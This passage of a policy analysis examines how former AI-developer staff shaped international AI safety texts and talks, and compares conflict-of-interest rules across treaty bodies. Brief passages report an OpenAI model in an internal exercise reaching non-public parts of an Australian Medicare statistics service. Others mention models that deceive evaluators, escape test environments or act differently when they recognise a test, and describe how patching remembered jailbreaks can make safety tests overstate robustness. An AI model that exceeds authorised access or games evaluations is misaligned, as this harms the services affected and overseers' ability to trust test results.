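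The April hires could not have introduced the idea, because DSIT had adopted it six months earlier. They could have affected the Seoul wording, although no public draft connects either man with a particular phrase. The timing of Leung's arrival makes her influence on the October paper more plausible, but the public dates are too imprecise to show that she worked on it. The clearest link is Christiano's seat on the advisory board, along with the taskforce's partnership with ARC Evals. Neither required anyone to leave a developer for a government job. Part-time advice may have mattered more than recruitment, at least in 2023.

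### Other routes for the same idea

Anyone in the British government could have read about responsible scaling, because Anthropic and ARC Evals had published the essentials online a month before DSIT published its paper. A May 2023 paper led by Google DeepMind had already argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. Leung and Christiano both co-wrote it, so the influence of the published work cannot be neatly separated from the influence of the people.

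Companies also had direct access, which is the best documented route of influence and did not depend on anyone changing jobs. Before Bletchley, the technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and they did so on the day DSIT released its paper. Anthropic had a finished policy, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented it at the summit as a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it.

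In the United States, NIST's AI consortium gives companies another way to influence testing standards. It started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners and grew to about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or goals. If a company's phrase appeared in an American position, a researcher could not tell whether it came from a former employee or the consortium.

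The idea may also have spread because it was good. In October 2023 a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University urged companies to commit to specific safety measures if their models showed specific dangerous capabilities. Most of the group worked in universities, and Yao's support suggests that the idea could appeal in China too. Technical merit helps explain why thresholds survived a negotiation between many governments, but it explains less well why they did better than other serious proposals, such as licences for frontier models or a limit on computing power.

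On this evidence, thresholds came from a small community of researchers who moved between companies, non-profits and universities. Governments would probably have heard of thresholds even if they had hired none of these researchers, but former developer staff may have made the idea easier for officials to trust and use.

### Thresholds after Seoul

The companies kept their Seoul promises better than the governments did. METR counted 12 published company policies by March 2025. Ministers had intended to develop shared proposals in time for the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summit's declaration set no thresholds, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

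Regional rules now include thresholds instead. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, asks developers to define risk tiers by what their models can do, which brings back the original trigger. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In both places, developers still set their own thresholds. A purely voluntary policy is even weaker, since a company can loosen its thresholds when they become inconvenient.

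In September 2026 Amodei proposed a stricter version. An independent evaluator would work inside each developer with continuing access to training, and checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, compares this with Chinese practice. China's latest safety framework covers self-improving models, models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments, and it calls for safety checks during training. But the framework is guidance, and China's binding rules do not give outside evaluators a lasting place inside companies. Amodei's plan is not American law either. The two countries increasingly worry about the same capabilities but have not agreed on what should happen when a model acquires them.

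### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. Public accounts of the talks name politicians and economic officials, but no former developer employees or technical advisers on either side.

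Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the 2026 AI talks with China. When planning began in July, neither side had decided who else would attend, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). One source said China wanted technical rather than political discussions. The first session nevertheless took place within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting favoured finance and trade officials. In 2024, by contrast, White House technology official Tarun Chhabra jointly led the American side at talks in Geneva, and he joined Anthropic only afterwards.

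Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports, citing a source, that before the September talks Washington floated a plan to ask companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyber attacks. The plan suited the developers well, but none of their former employees is known to have been involved. The administration already preferred voluntary measures at home, so a position that companies like is poor evidence that their former staff wrote it.

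Politics also decided the main term. In July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had expected the United States and China to begin by defining a frontier AI model. At the September summit, the most visible discussion of language was about Trump's preference for "super intelligence". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Days later Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it. For now it has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, but the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Choosing the name did not require technical staff, but they could matter a good deal to the definition,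 which might change which products American law covers.

The incident channel needs technical work most urgently, because someone must decide which incidents to report. The American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

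These tests can require different responses to the same incident. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI later reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not. An adviser who has worked at a developer would know how often agents do this, and that Triolo's lower threshold would produce many more embarrassing reports about companies like her former employer.

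Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who might work through existing safety institutions. That could give the US centre a role, though neither government has announced one. Shortly before the November talks, neither the channel's staffing nor what an alert would trigger was public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sources told Reuters that the channel was not yet working and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly, in an account carried by VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

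The two governments had hoped to announce something on AI when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

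The one concrete result, as Bessent described it, was an understanding about military AI. He gave two versions of it in a single interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other requires that no "major military operation" start without a human involved. Only the first version would cover an AI system that picks a single target or reroutes a supply convoy. Neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

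The United States could produce an agreed text when it wanted one. Days earlier, it and nine partners had signed a declaration on AI supply chains, and the State Department published the wording. A competent drafter from any background would have made the two sides at Shenzhen choose between Bessent's versions, or at least notice that they differed.

### Better proposals or fewer of them

A delegation with no experience of frontier models may ask for promises that nobody can check, such as a promise that developers will never train a deceptive model. A former developer employee would ask what evidence would show a breach, and would warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. She could suggest a narrower promise, such as giving an institute a version of each model with its safeguards removed several weeks before release. NIST notes that developers frequently give the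 US centre models with reduced safeguards, so she would know that the request is practical. Without that access, testers may learn only how well a model refuses, not what it could do if someone bypassed its refusals.

An adviser who used to work for a developer may also demand more than an outsider would, because she may have run the very test that a company insists is impossible. Irving's doubts about the industry's incentives are not what one would expect from a lobbyist. At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the threshold, which went beyond what most of the signatories had published by then.

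The opposing argument holds even if she favoured no one. An honest adviser who is asked what is feasible will think first of what she has seen done. Responsible scaling already existed as a finished company policy. No developer had a working example of licensing, a cap on computing power or independent control over releases, so these looked harder, although governments license medicines and nuclear reactors. Earlier in 2023, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Responsible scaling gave ministers something to agree on that let development continue in the meantime, and the word "scaling" implied that it would. Each later text built on the one before, which made the first choice harder to reopen.

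Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such policies before they promised at Seoul to write one. States therefore gained comparatively little from the three companies whose models worried them most, and gained mostly from the other 13. Governments failed to agree on common thresholds by the Paris summit, and developers continued to set their own. On thresholds, the strongest argument for the advisers concerns what to measure, while the strongest argument against them concerns who decides. Direct lobbying or ministers' own reluctance to regulate may have contributed more to the narrowing than any adviser did.

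The most useful record would be a list of the options officials considered before drafting began, with the reason for rejecting each. If DSIT dropped licensing in 2023 because nobody could define which models would need a licence, that would support the view that technical advice made the position more realistic. If it dropped licensing because companies would not accept it, the advice protected existing practice, regardless of who gave it.

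Successive drafts that record who made each change could also show who replaced "dangerous capabilities" with "intolerable risk" before the Seoul summit, and whether the new wording first appeared in a company's email. Officials should record each claim that something could not be done, and the evidence for it. If a university team runs a supposedly impossible test a year later without a developer's help, the claim probably reflected habit or interest rather than a scientific limit. A comparison with a delegation that had no former developer staff would show whether that delegation kept more options open, and whether anyone could have verified those options.

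Britain normally transfers government records to its National Archives after 20 years, so records from the Bletchley summit are due there in 2043 and those from Seoul in 2044. People can request them earlier under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act has exemptions for policy advice and international relations. Publishing a short drafting history once a text is final would give away little, because the negotiation would already be over.

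## Disclosure and exclusion rules for delegations and expert panels

When a government sends an adviser to international talks, its own ethics officials decide whether her shares or her last job create a conflict of interest. The decision also affects the other governments at the talks, but they seldom have a say in it because states choose their own delegates.

International bodies mostly check credentials, the letters in which states name the people who may act for them. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC), the global tobacco treaty, has unusually strict rules on industry influence. Yet credentials for its 2025 meeting on illicit trade had to give little more than each person's name, job and institution, according to its *Practical Guide for Participants* (2025). A state can still take part if its letter is faulty. At the treaty's main conference that year, the officers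 who reviewed the credentials found those of Comoros incomplete but recommended that its delegates take part provisionally "with all rights", WHO FCTC reported.

Governments have reasons not to let other states reject their delegates. A majority that could reject a delegate for a conflict of interest could also use that power to exclude an effective opponent, and a small country may have no one else to send. Disclosure is easier to agree on because each state still chooses its own delegate, and the others can decide how much weight to give her advice.

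Unlike delegates, members of expert panels normally serve in their own names, so the body that appoints them can set conditions. The table compares the rules for two kinds of expert panel with those for delegations and observers (companies, charities and other organisations that attend without a vote).

| Who the rules cover | What they declare | Who checks | What follows from a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
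| Montreal Protocol expert panels | Jobs, shares, funding and family interests, every year | Co-chairs and fellow members | Partial or full recusal, by vote if necessary |
| Tobacco treaty delegations | The state confirms that it has observed the rule on industry influence; a personal form is optional | The state itself | The state decides |
| Tobacco treaty observers | Ties to the industry | The treaty's screening process | Possible refusal of access |
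| Climate conference delegations | Affiliation | Anyone who reads the published list | Publicity |
| Climate conference observers | Affiliation and, if they choose, funding | Anyone who reads the published list | Publicity, including for a refusal to answer |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Financial, professional and personal interests | Not specified in the founding resolution | Not specified in the founding resolution |

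### The Montreal Protocol's experts

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its member states rely on a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel of about 20 people, and on several technical committees, to tell them which substitutes work and what they cost. As with AI, many of the experts on these questions work for the manufacturers.

Takeshi Eriguchi, for example, co-chairs the committee on medical and chemical uses. He is also a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs and HFCs, two groups of chemicals that the treaty controls. Anyone can read this in his signed declaration on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* page. The parties decided that they needed people like him and that readers should know who employs them.

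The parties tightened the rules by updating the disclosure guidelines in 2006 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XVIII/19*). They later asked the panel to revise its draft recusal guidelines to take account of other international bodies' practices, and adopted the revised guidelines in 2012 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXIV/8*).

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* require members to disclose potential conflicts every year and report any material change within 30 days. Members list patents, jobs and shares that they, their partners or their dependants hold in anything the panel considers, but may leave out general mutual funds. They must also disclose who pays for their participation and whether they advise a government on its position.

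A member may withhold commercially confidential information, but she must declare that she is doing so and stay out of every discussion and decision on related topics. This rule would suit former developer staff well, because they could not use a duty of secrecy to an old employer to justify taking part without explanation.

The guidelines apply only to current interests. A job that has ended does not count if it can no longer reasonably affect the member's judgement. A pending job application counts, but the possibility of applying one day does not. A strong opinion is not a conflict of interest either, and the panel is supposed to include people with different perspectives and affiliations to balance such opinions.

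If a doubt arises, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle it. They can consult an advisory body of senior treaty officers or ask for an outside mediator. As a last resort, three-quarters of the other panel members (15 of 19 on a panel of 20) can vote to exclude the member from a defined area of work. The panel needs only a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes out of 20, to dismiss a member altogether, although she can appeal to the parties. For ordinary committee members, the committee's co-chairs decide on recusal, and the panel hears appeals.

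The high threshold for recusal protects experts from colleagues who dislike their conclusions. It also means that a few friends can block a recusal, and people who have worked together for years may not want to force a vote. As a compromise, a member with a conflict may be allowed to join a discussion but not the decision, and a fully recused member may still answer questions if the panel asks.

These rules do not cover the treaty negotiations. The panel presents technical and economic information but does not recommend policy, and its members cannot represent a party to the treaty while serving on it. The diplomats who use its reports are subject to their own governments' rules, so a company that wanted to influence the final text could try to place someone in a delegation instead.

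### The tobacco treaty's Article 5.3

Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty requires parties to protect their public health policies from the industry's commercial interests. WHO FCTC's *Conduct of business and procedural matters* (2025) summarises two recommendations from the treaty's guidelines that apply this to delegations. Under recommendation 4.9, parties should not nominate to their delegations anyone employed by the tobacco industry or by an entity working to further its interests. Recommendation 8.3 extends this to representatives of state-owned tobacco companies.

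For a time, conferences of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) barred parties' delegates who had a direct affiliation with the tobacco industry. At the 2016 conference in New Delhi, the parties could not agree whether to screen delegates and deny them access, or even whether to ask them to sign declarations. *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (WHO FCTC, 2018) then proposed a compromise for the next conference.

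The draft included a voluntary form on which state delegates could declare that they had not worked for the tobacco industry in the last five years, and that they had never had a professional relationship with a tobacco company or received funding from one. Delegates who could not make these declarations could explain why on the form. Non-governmental organisations would have to submit a form, and any with a conflict would lose their observer status until the conference reviewed the case. Stella Bialous, a tobacco control researcher, told Devex that the proposal would help even though it was voluntary for states, because more transparency about who was present was useful in itself.

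The parties adopted a slightly different rule, under which each party must confirm that it observed Article 5.3 and was "mindful" of the two recommendations when choosing its delegates. According to Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021), it may do so through the declaration form or in any format that suits its own law and procedures. Observers, journalists and members of the public go through a separate screening process.

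Corporate Accountability, which campaigns against industry influence, calls these measures a powerful safeguard. That seems fair as far as observers are concerned. In 2025, representatives of Brazil's tobacco sector travelled to Geneva for the conference with a group of parliamentarians and could not get in. But Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that they held several meetings in Geneva with Brazil's permanent representative to the UN.

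The safeguard is much weaker for governments. The required sentence covers the whole delegation, so it reveals nothing about any one delegate. It also doesn't address how a state arrives at its position, and a company that helps write a delegation's instructions has less need for a seat on it. Tobacco Tactics found that, before the same conference, the Honduran government had met British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International with the stated aim of coordinating the country's position.

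A rule about employment also misses officials who sympathise with an industry but have never worked for it. Cruz (2025) reported in *‘Tobacco industry-friendly’ officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference* that the Philippine government had ignored appeals from former cabinet secretaries about its choice of delegates. Critics saw the delegation as a case of industry influence, but a bloc of legislators from tobacco-growing provinces saw it as representing farmers and praised it for defending the country's right to review proposals.

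In an October 2025 statement, reposted in HIFA's *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations* (2025), the WHO FCTC secretariat warned that the tobacco industry was trying to place sympathetic people in national delegations or influence how states chose their delegates. There is little good evidence on how many states follow the recommendations. In an older WHO FCTC survey, more than half of 18 parties said they kept industry employees off their delegations, but the questions were optional and the sample was not representative.

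Delegations from poorer countries may be the most exposed to industry influence. Plotnikova, Hill and colleagues (2018) noted that attendance at the treaty's conferences was falling and that travel support for low- and middle-income countries had been cut, while the industry tried to influence who attended. In AI talks too, a ministry that can afford to send only one person will find it hard to refuse an expert offered for free.

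The tobacco rules are based on what the treaty's guidance describes as an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Most governments do not see AI developers this way. They want the companies' products and often their help with testing, so a general ban on developers' employees would have much less support. Governments would more readily accept a requirement that each state confirm it has checked its delegates' interests.

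### Affiliation and funding at climate conferences

The UN climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, has relied on disclosure. Since 2023 it has collected and published more information about who attends its annual conferences and which organisations they belong to. Starting with the COP30 conference in Brazil in November 2025, it has invited observers and people with "global climate action" badges to name the immediate source of their funding and declare that their participation is in line with the goals of the climate treaties.

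Both answers are optional, according to UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*, although The Independent reported that the rules required participants to state their funding. The published list shows who declined to answer. This is a clever arrangement for a body with little power over its participants, because journalists can ask those who declined why they did so.

The new questions do not apply to people whom governments bring. A state can give "party" badges to its delegation and "party overflow" badges to extra guests. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted about 599 fossil fuel lobbyists with overflow badges at COP30 and, according to Impakter, another 164 with government badges. The totals depend on whom the coalition counts as a lobbyist and on what those people or their employers made public, but they are good enough to show that many industry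 representatives attended on badges that the funding questions did not cover.

Governments answered even the older question about affiliation poorly. Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* examined the official list of participants and found that 54% of people in national delegations had either not disclosed their type of affiliation or chosen a vague category such as "Guest". Russia, Tanzania, South Africa and Mexico gave no affiliation for any delegate with a party badge. Some of the missing entries probably belonged to civil servants whose ministries didn't complete the form, but a reader of the list can't tell them apart from company staff.

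Transparency International welcomed the changes for COP30 but asked for binding rules on conflicts of interest, compulsory disclosure of funding and affiliation, and a way to enforce them. Stricter rules for observers alone could make matters worse. Before COP29, the coordinator of a group of research organisations warned that smaller quotas would push more observers to ask governments for overflow badges (Climate Home News, *Bigger share of COP29 badges for Global South NGOs upsets rich-country groups*). Governments would then control who got in. Disclosure rules could have the same effect if they are stricter for observers than for people on government badges.

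### Company staff in shipping and seabed delegations

Company employees have sat openly in state delegations at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. In its 2017 report *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization*, InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, found direct business interests in 31% of the national delegations at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee.

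The figure counts countries, so a delegation with one shipowner among ten officials adds as much to it as a delegation made up entirely of company staff. It also cannot show who wrote a country's position or whether the company employee ever spoke. In its 2018 study of the IMO's governance, Transparency International concentrated on the rules, objecting that governments could appoint private employees who were then subject to no conflict-of-interest rules at the agency.

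Some private-sector delegates work for companies that do a state's work under contract. The Marshall Islands, which has one of the world's largest registered shipping fleets, leaves its ship registry to a private company based in Virginia, and the company's staff have served in the country's delegation. They know the registry better than any Marshallese official, but their company earns more when shipowners like the rules. An AI delegation could end up in a similar position if a government contracted out its model testing and then sent the contractor to the talks.

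The IMO has since opened more of its papers and meetings to the public. This makes it easier to see what a delegation argues for, but member states still choose their own delegates.

Disclosing a delegate's interests does not stop a company executive from speaking for a state. In February 2019 Gerard Barron, the chief executive of the mining company DeepGreen, spoke from Nauru's seat at the council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters. Nauru sponsored a DeepGreen subsidiary that held an exploration contract. Barron appeared openly as the head of the company, so the other states knew his interests, but they still had to listen to him as Nauru's representative.

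The same authority has much stricter rules for its experts. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars members of the authority's Legal and Technical Commission, which reviews mining applications and drafts rules, from having any financial interest in seabed exploration or mining. A state can therefore include a seabed mining investor in its delegation, but the investor cannot serve on the commission.

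### Rules for international AI work

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has its own conflict-of-interest terms. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their term runs from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

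The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, requires every candidate to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality. Candidates disclose these in their nomination, and members must keep the disclosure up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so a developer can have at most two employees on the panel, though the limit would not obviously apply to its former employees.

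The wording on disclosure is broad enough to cover a former employee's shares. But the resolution does not specify who should check candidates' disclosures or what should happen if a member has a conflict. The Secretary-General recommends candidates and the General Assembly appoints them, so either could refuse someone before appointment. It is less clear who would act if a member acquired an interest afterward.

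When the Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine supported the initiative but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, as reported in Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The objection may have been well founded, but it was bound to look political too, because Ukraine was at war with Russia and raised it in a full meeting of the Assembly. A small committee that had read all 40 declarations and published its reasons could have dealt with it better.

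The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with support from a secretariat at UK AISI, also summarises research for governments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, listed companies that had reviewed drafts, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a list shows which current employers had a chance to comment, but it would not identify a university contributor who had left one of those companies the year before and still held equity in it. The ozone panels' fuller declarations are therefore a better model for the report's writers and editors.

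Delegates to AI summits and the network of institutes act for governments, so they are constrained mainly by their home governments' rules. A summit host, or UK AISI as the network's coordinator, could still borrow from the tobacco treaty and ask each government to confirm in its nomination letter that it has checked its delegates' interests in developers. It would also be sensible to ask for the name of the official who checked, because a named official is more likely to have done so.

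### A model declaration for a technical adviser

Suppose a safety researcher left a developer on 12 June 2026 and now advises her government on model testing. Eight months after she left, the government wants to send her to talks on which AI incidents states should report to one another. She still owns shares in the developer. A declaration for the other delegations might read as follows.

> I am a technical adviser in the delegation of [state] to the talks on AI incident reporting that begin on 12 February 2027. I worked for [developer] as a safety researcher from March 2022 to 12 June 2026. I have no right to return, and I have not applied for or discussed a job with any developer since I left. I own 3,000 shares in [developer], worth between $1 million and $5 million at its last funding round, which I cannot sell without the company's consent. I hold no options or unvested shares, and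 my partner and dependants have no financial interest in any developer. I may not disclose [developer]'s unpublished work, but no agreement prevents me from criticising the company. If my duty of confidentiality stops me from explaining the basis of my advice, I will tell the head of my delegation and leave that discussion. Until I sell my shares, I will not advise on an incident that involves [developer], or draft any definition or threshold that determines which companies must report. I may answer factual questions on these subjects if the head of my delegation asks, and she will keep a record of my answers. [Name], an ethics official in [ministry], set these limits on [date]. I will report any change to this information before the next session, and in any case within 30 days. Other delegations may see this declaration, and my government may publish it.

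The promise to stand aside follows a 2024 change by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity's protocol on genetic resources. They added an undertaking to the disclosure form for their expert groups, in which members agree in advance to recuse themselves if a conflict is established. This avoids a later argument about whether disclosure alone was enough. The limit on definitions is there because a definition can exempt a company without naming it. Some countries' laws will require more, as section 208 might for an American official with these shares.

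The declaration gives a range for the value of the shares because other delegations need to know that the sum is large, but don't need the exact figure. The 30-day limit comes from the ozone panels. It would be too slow by itself for a negotiation that lasts a week, so she must also report changes before each session.

If the precedents applied to AI developers, they would differ widely in how they treated someone who left a developer for government and kept her shares in it. On a panel like the Montreal Protocol's, she would have to disclose the shares, but her old job would probably not count as a conflict by itself. Her colleagues on the panel would exclude her from work on her former employer's models, though they might still ask her questions. They would find it harder to decide whether she could work on a general testing standard, because it could raise or lower the value of her shares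 along with everyone else's. She could not join the panel at all while she represented her government.

Under the tobacco treaty's recommendations, her government could include her in its delegation and truthfully confirm that it had followed the rules, because recommendation 4.9 covers only people who work for the industry now. The 2018 draft form would have revealed more, because she could not have declared five years free of industry employment and would have had to leave that box blank or explain. The form did not mention shares, but under the same draft, invitation letters would have included an instruction not to nominate any "beneficiary of the proceeds of the tobacco trade", which arguably includes shareholders.

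A former employee of a frontier AI developer might join a ministry and keep her shares in the developer. At a climate conference, she would list the ministry as her affiliation, which would be accurate but would not disclose her shares to the other delegations. She could have joined the IMO delegations that InfluenceMap studied while still working for the developer. At the seabed authority, she could speak for her government, as Barron did for Nauru, but she would have to sell her shares before sitting on the expert commission.

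For the UN's AI panel, she would disclose the job and the shares when her government nominated her. The Secretary-General would then have to decide whether to recommend her, and the resolution contains no published standard for that decision. If the Assembly appointed her, the panel's co-chairs would face the same question each time a chapter touched on her former employer. They could adopt the ozone panels' procedure.

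## Officials who leave to work for AI developers

An official who joins a developer brings knowledge from government, and the value of that knowledge to the company depends on her old job. A tester may know how an institute attacks models and what flaws it found in a competitor's. A negotiator may know which concessions her government was ready to make. A minister's aide may know no secrets but still knows which officials to contact.

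### Test methods and unpublished results

Elizabeth Kelly led the US AI Safety Institute, as the US centre was then called, for its first year. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she oversaw the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and left in February 2025. She later became Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. A biography by the conference organiser Concordia (*Elizabeth Kelly*) describes the job as ensuring that AI benefits all humanity, which is very different work from testing models.

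In late 2024 the institute and UK AISI jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Kelly was running a body that tested models from both her future employer and its main rival. NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her duties as leadership, management and oversight, so she probably knew the terms of the agreements and the main findings better than the details of any test. No public evidence suggests that she passed on anything confidential. OpenAI could still reasonably ask whether she saw results about its models that the institute did not publish.

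A departing tester, like a returning secondee, can help a developer prepare for a test without taking any documents. Suppose an institute tries 40 ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and 12 of them (30%) work. A tester who moves to the developer remembers nine of the 12, and her new colleagues block only those nine. When the institute repeats the test on the next model, only three attacks (7.5%) work, but a criminal using a new attack would find the model about as easy to break as before.

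Institutes often tell developers about weaknesses so that the developers can fix them. The harm comes when a developer blocks the specific examples but leaves the underlying flaw. An institute that writes new attacks for each model therefore loses less when a tester joins a developer. It can do less about what the tester knows of a competitor's model, although that knowledge becomes much less useful once the competitor replaces the model.

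Paul Christiano can use his knowledge of testing more directly at OpenAI than Kelly can in her job. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which the Foundation says governs safety practices across all of OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined it. A month before these appointments, he had returned to running the Alignment Research Center.

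When OpenAI formed its safety committee in 2024, it first gave the committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and then make recommendations. That September, Sam Altman left the committee, and it gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). Someone who wants to stop a dangerous release may be able to do more from this committee than from UK AISI or the US centre, since neither can block a release.

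Christiano's recusal keeps him, as an OpenAI director, out of the government's model tests, but it does not limit what knowledge he uses when the committee judges OpenAI's next model. Much of this will be general experience, such as knowing which tests a model can fool, and competitors have no good reason to object to that. They would have good reason if he remembered how one of their unreleased models had failed and let it influence his advice to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot see how he separates the two kinds of knowledge, and he may not always find it easy to do so.

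The OpenAI Foundation calls him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". His public statements have not become more reassuring since he joined. In November 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

The two most prominent people to leave UK AISI in 2026 did not join developers. Jade Leung took a fellowship at Stanford and stayed on as vice-chair. Geoffrey Irving left to start an alignment research non-profit and planned to keep advising the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives family reasons for returning to California. He also writes that he used to think most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer, and now calls that "a bad take". He thinks companies' safety work covers a narrow range of strategies, partly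 because of groupthink. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but Irving could presumably have gone back to a developer.

### Negotiating positions

Tarun Chhabra helped lead the American side at the first formal US–China talks on AI and later joined Anthropic. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) confirms that he and Seth Center of the State Department led the delegation that met Chinese officials in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By February 2026 Chhabra was Anthropic's head of national security policy and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026).

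In its statement, the White House disclosed little about the talks beyond an exchange of views on safety and American concern about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chhabra would know what Washington had been prepared to offer next and which of the six Chinese bodies seemed to have authority. Some of that knowledge is no longer useful, because the Trump administration put the Treasury secretary in charge of the talks and moved them into a trade setting. The rest could still help Anthropic judge which proposals Beijing would take seriously.

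Chhabra's work on export controls may be more useful to Anthropic. From 2021 to 2025, he led the development of US policy on export controls and on investment to and from other countries, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. After the June 2026 export order against two of its models, Anthropic would want someone who knows how officials write such orders and what persuades them to make exceptions, and none of that knowledge has to be secret.

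Anthropic has also argued for tight controls on selling advanced chips to China, the policy Chhabra worked on in office. It is more likely that the company hired someone who already agreed with it than that he had been helping a future employer, because the first big set of chip controls dates from October 2022, when Anthropic was a small start-up.

A person who has helped to write an international text also knows which of its phrases are vague on purpose. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that in his first few days at the institute he was asked to comment on the wording of the Seoul commitments, to make sure the technical details were right. This is stronger evidence that a former developer employee influenced the text than anything in the published drafts, though he does not say which words he changed. Google DeepMind, his former employer, signed those commitments. If he had gone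 back, he could have advised the company on how little some of the phrases required.

### Political contacts

Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley Park summit as prime minister and left office in July 2024. ACOBA, the committee that examined former ministers' jobs at the time, records in *Sunak, Rishi* that he took senior adviser roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, announced in October 2025 and subject to conditions. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, also went to Anthropic under conditions.

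George Osborne was chancellor, Britain's finance minister, until 2016. In December 2025, OpenAI hired him to lead OpenAI for Countries, a programme that works with governments on data centres and the national use of AI. He cannot have brought confidential knowledge of frontier models from the Treasury, because they did not exist when he worked there. But a former finance minister knows how governments decide on large investments and can get meetings with the people who make those decisions.

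A change of administration can make former officials awkward hires for an AI developer. Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers early in 2025, which annoyed Trump officials working on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. By June, after months of searching, it was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. In February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reports that the appointment came amid months of public friction between the company and the White House.

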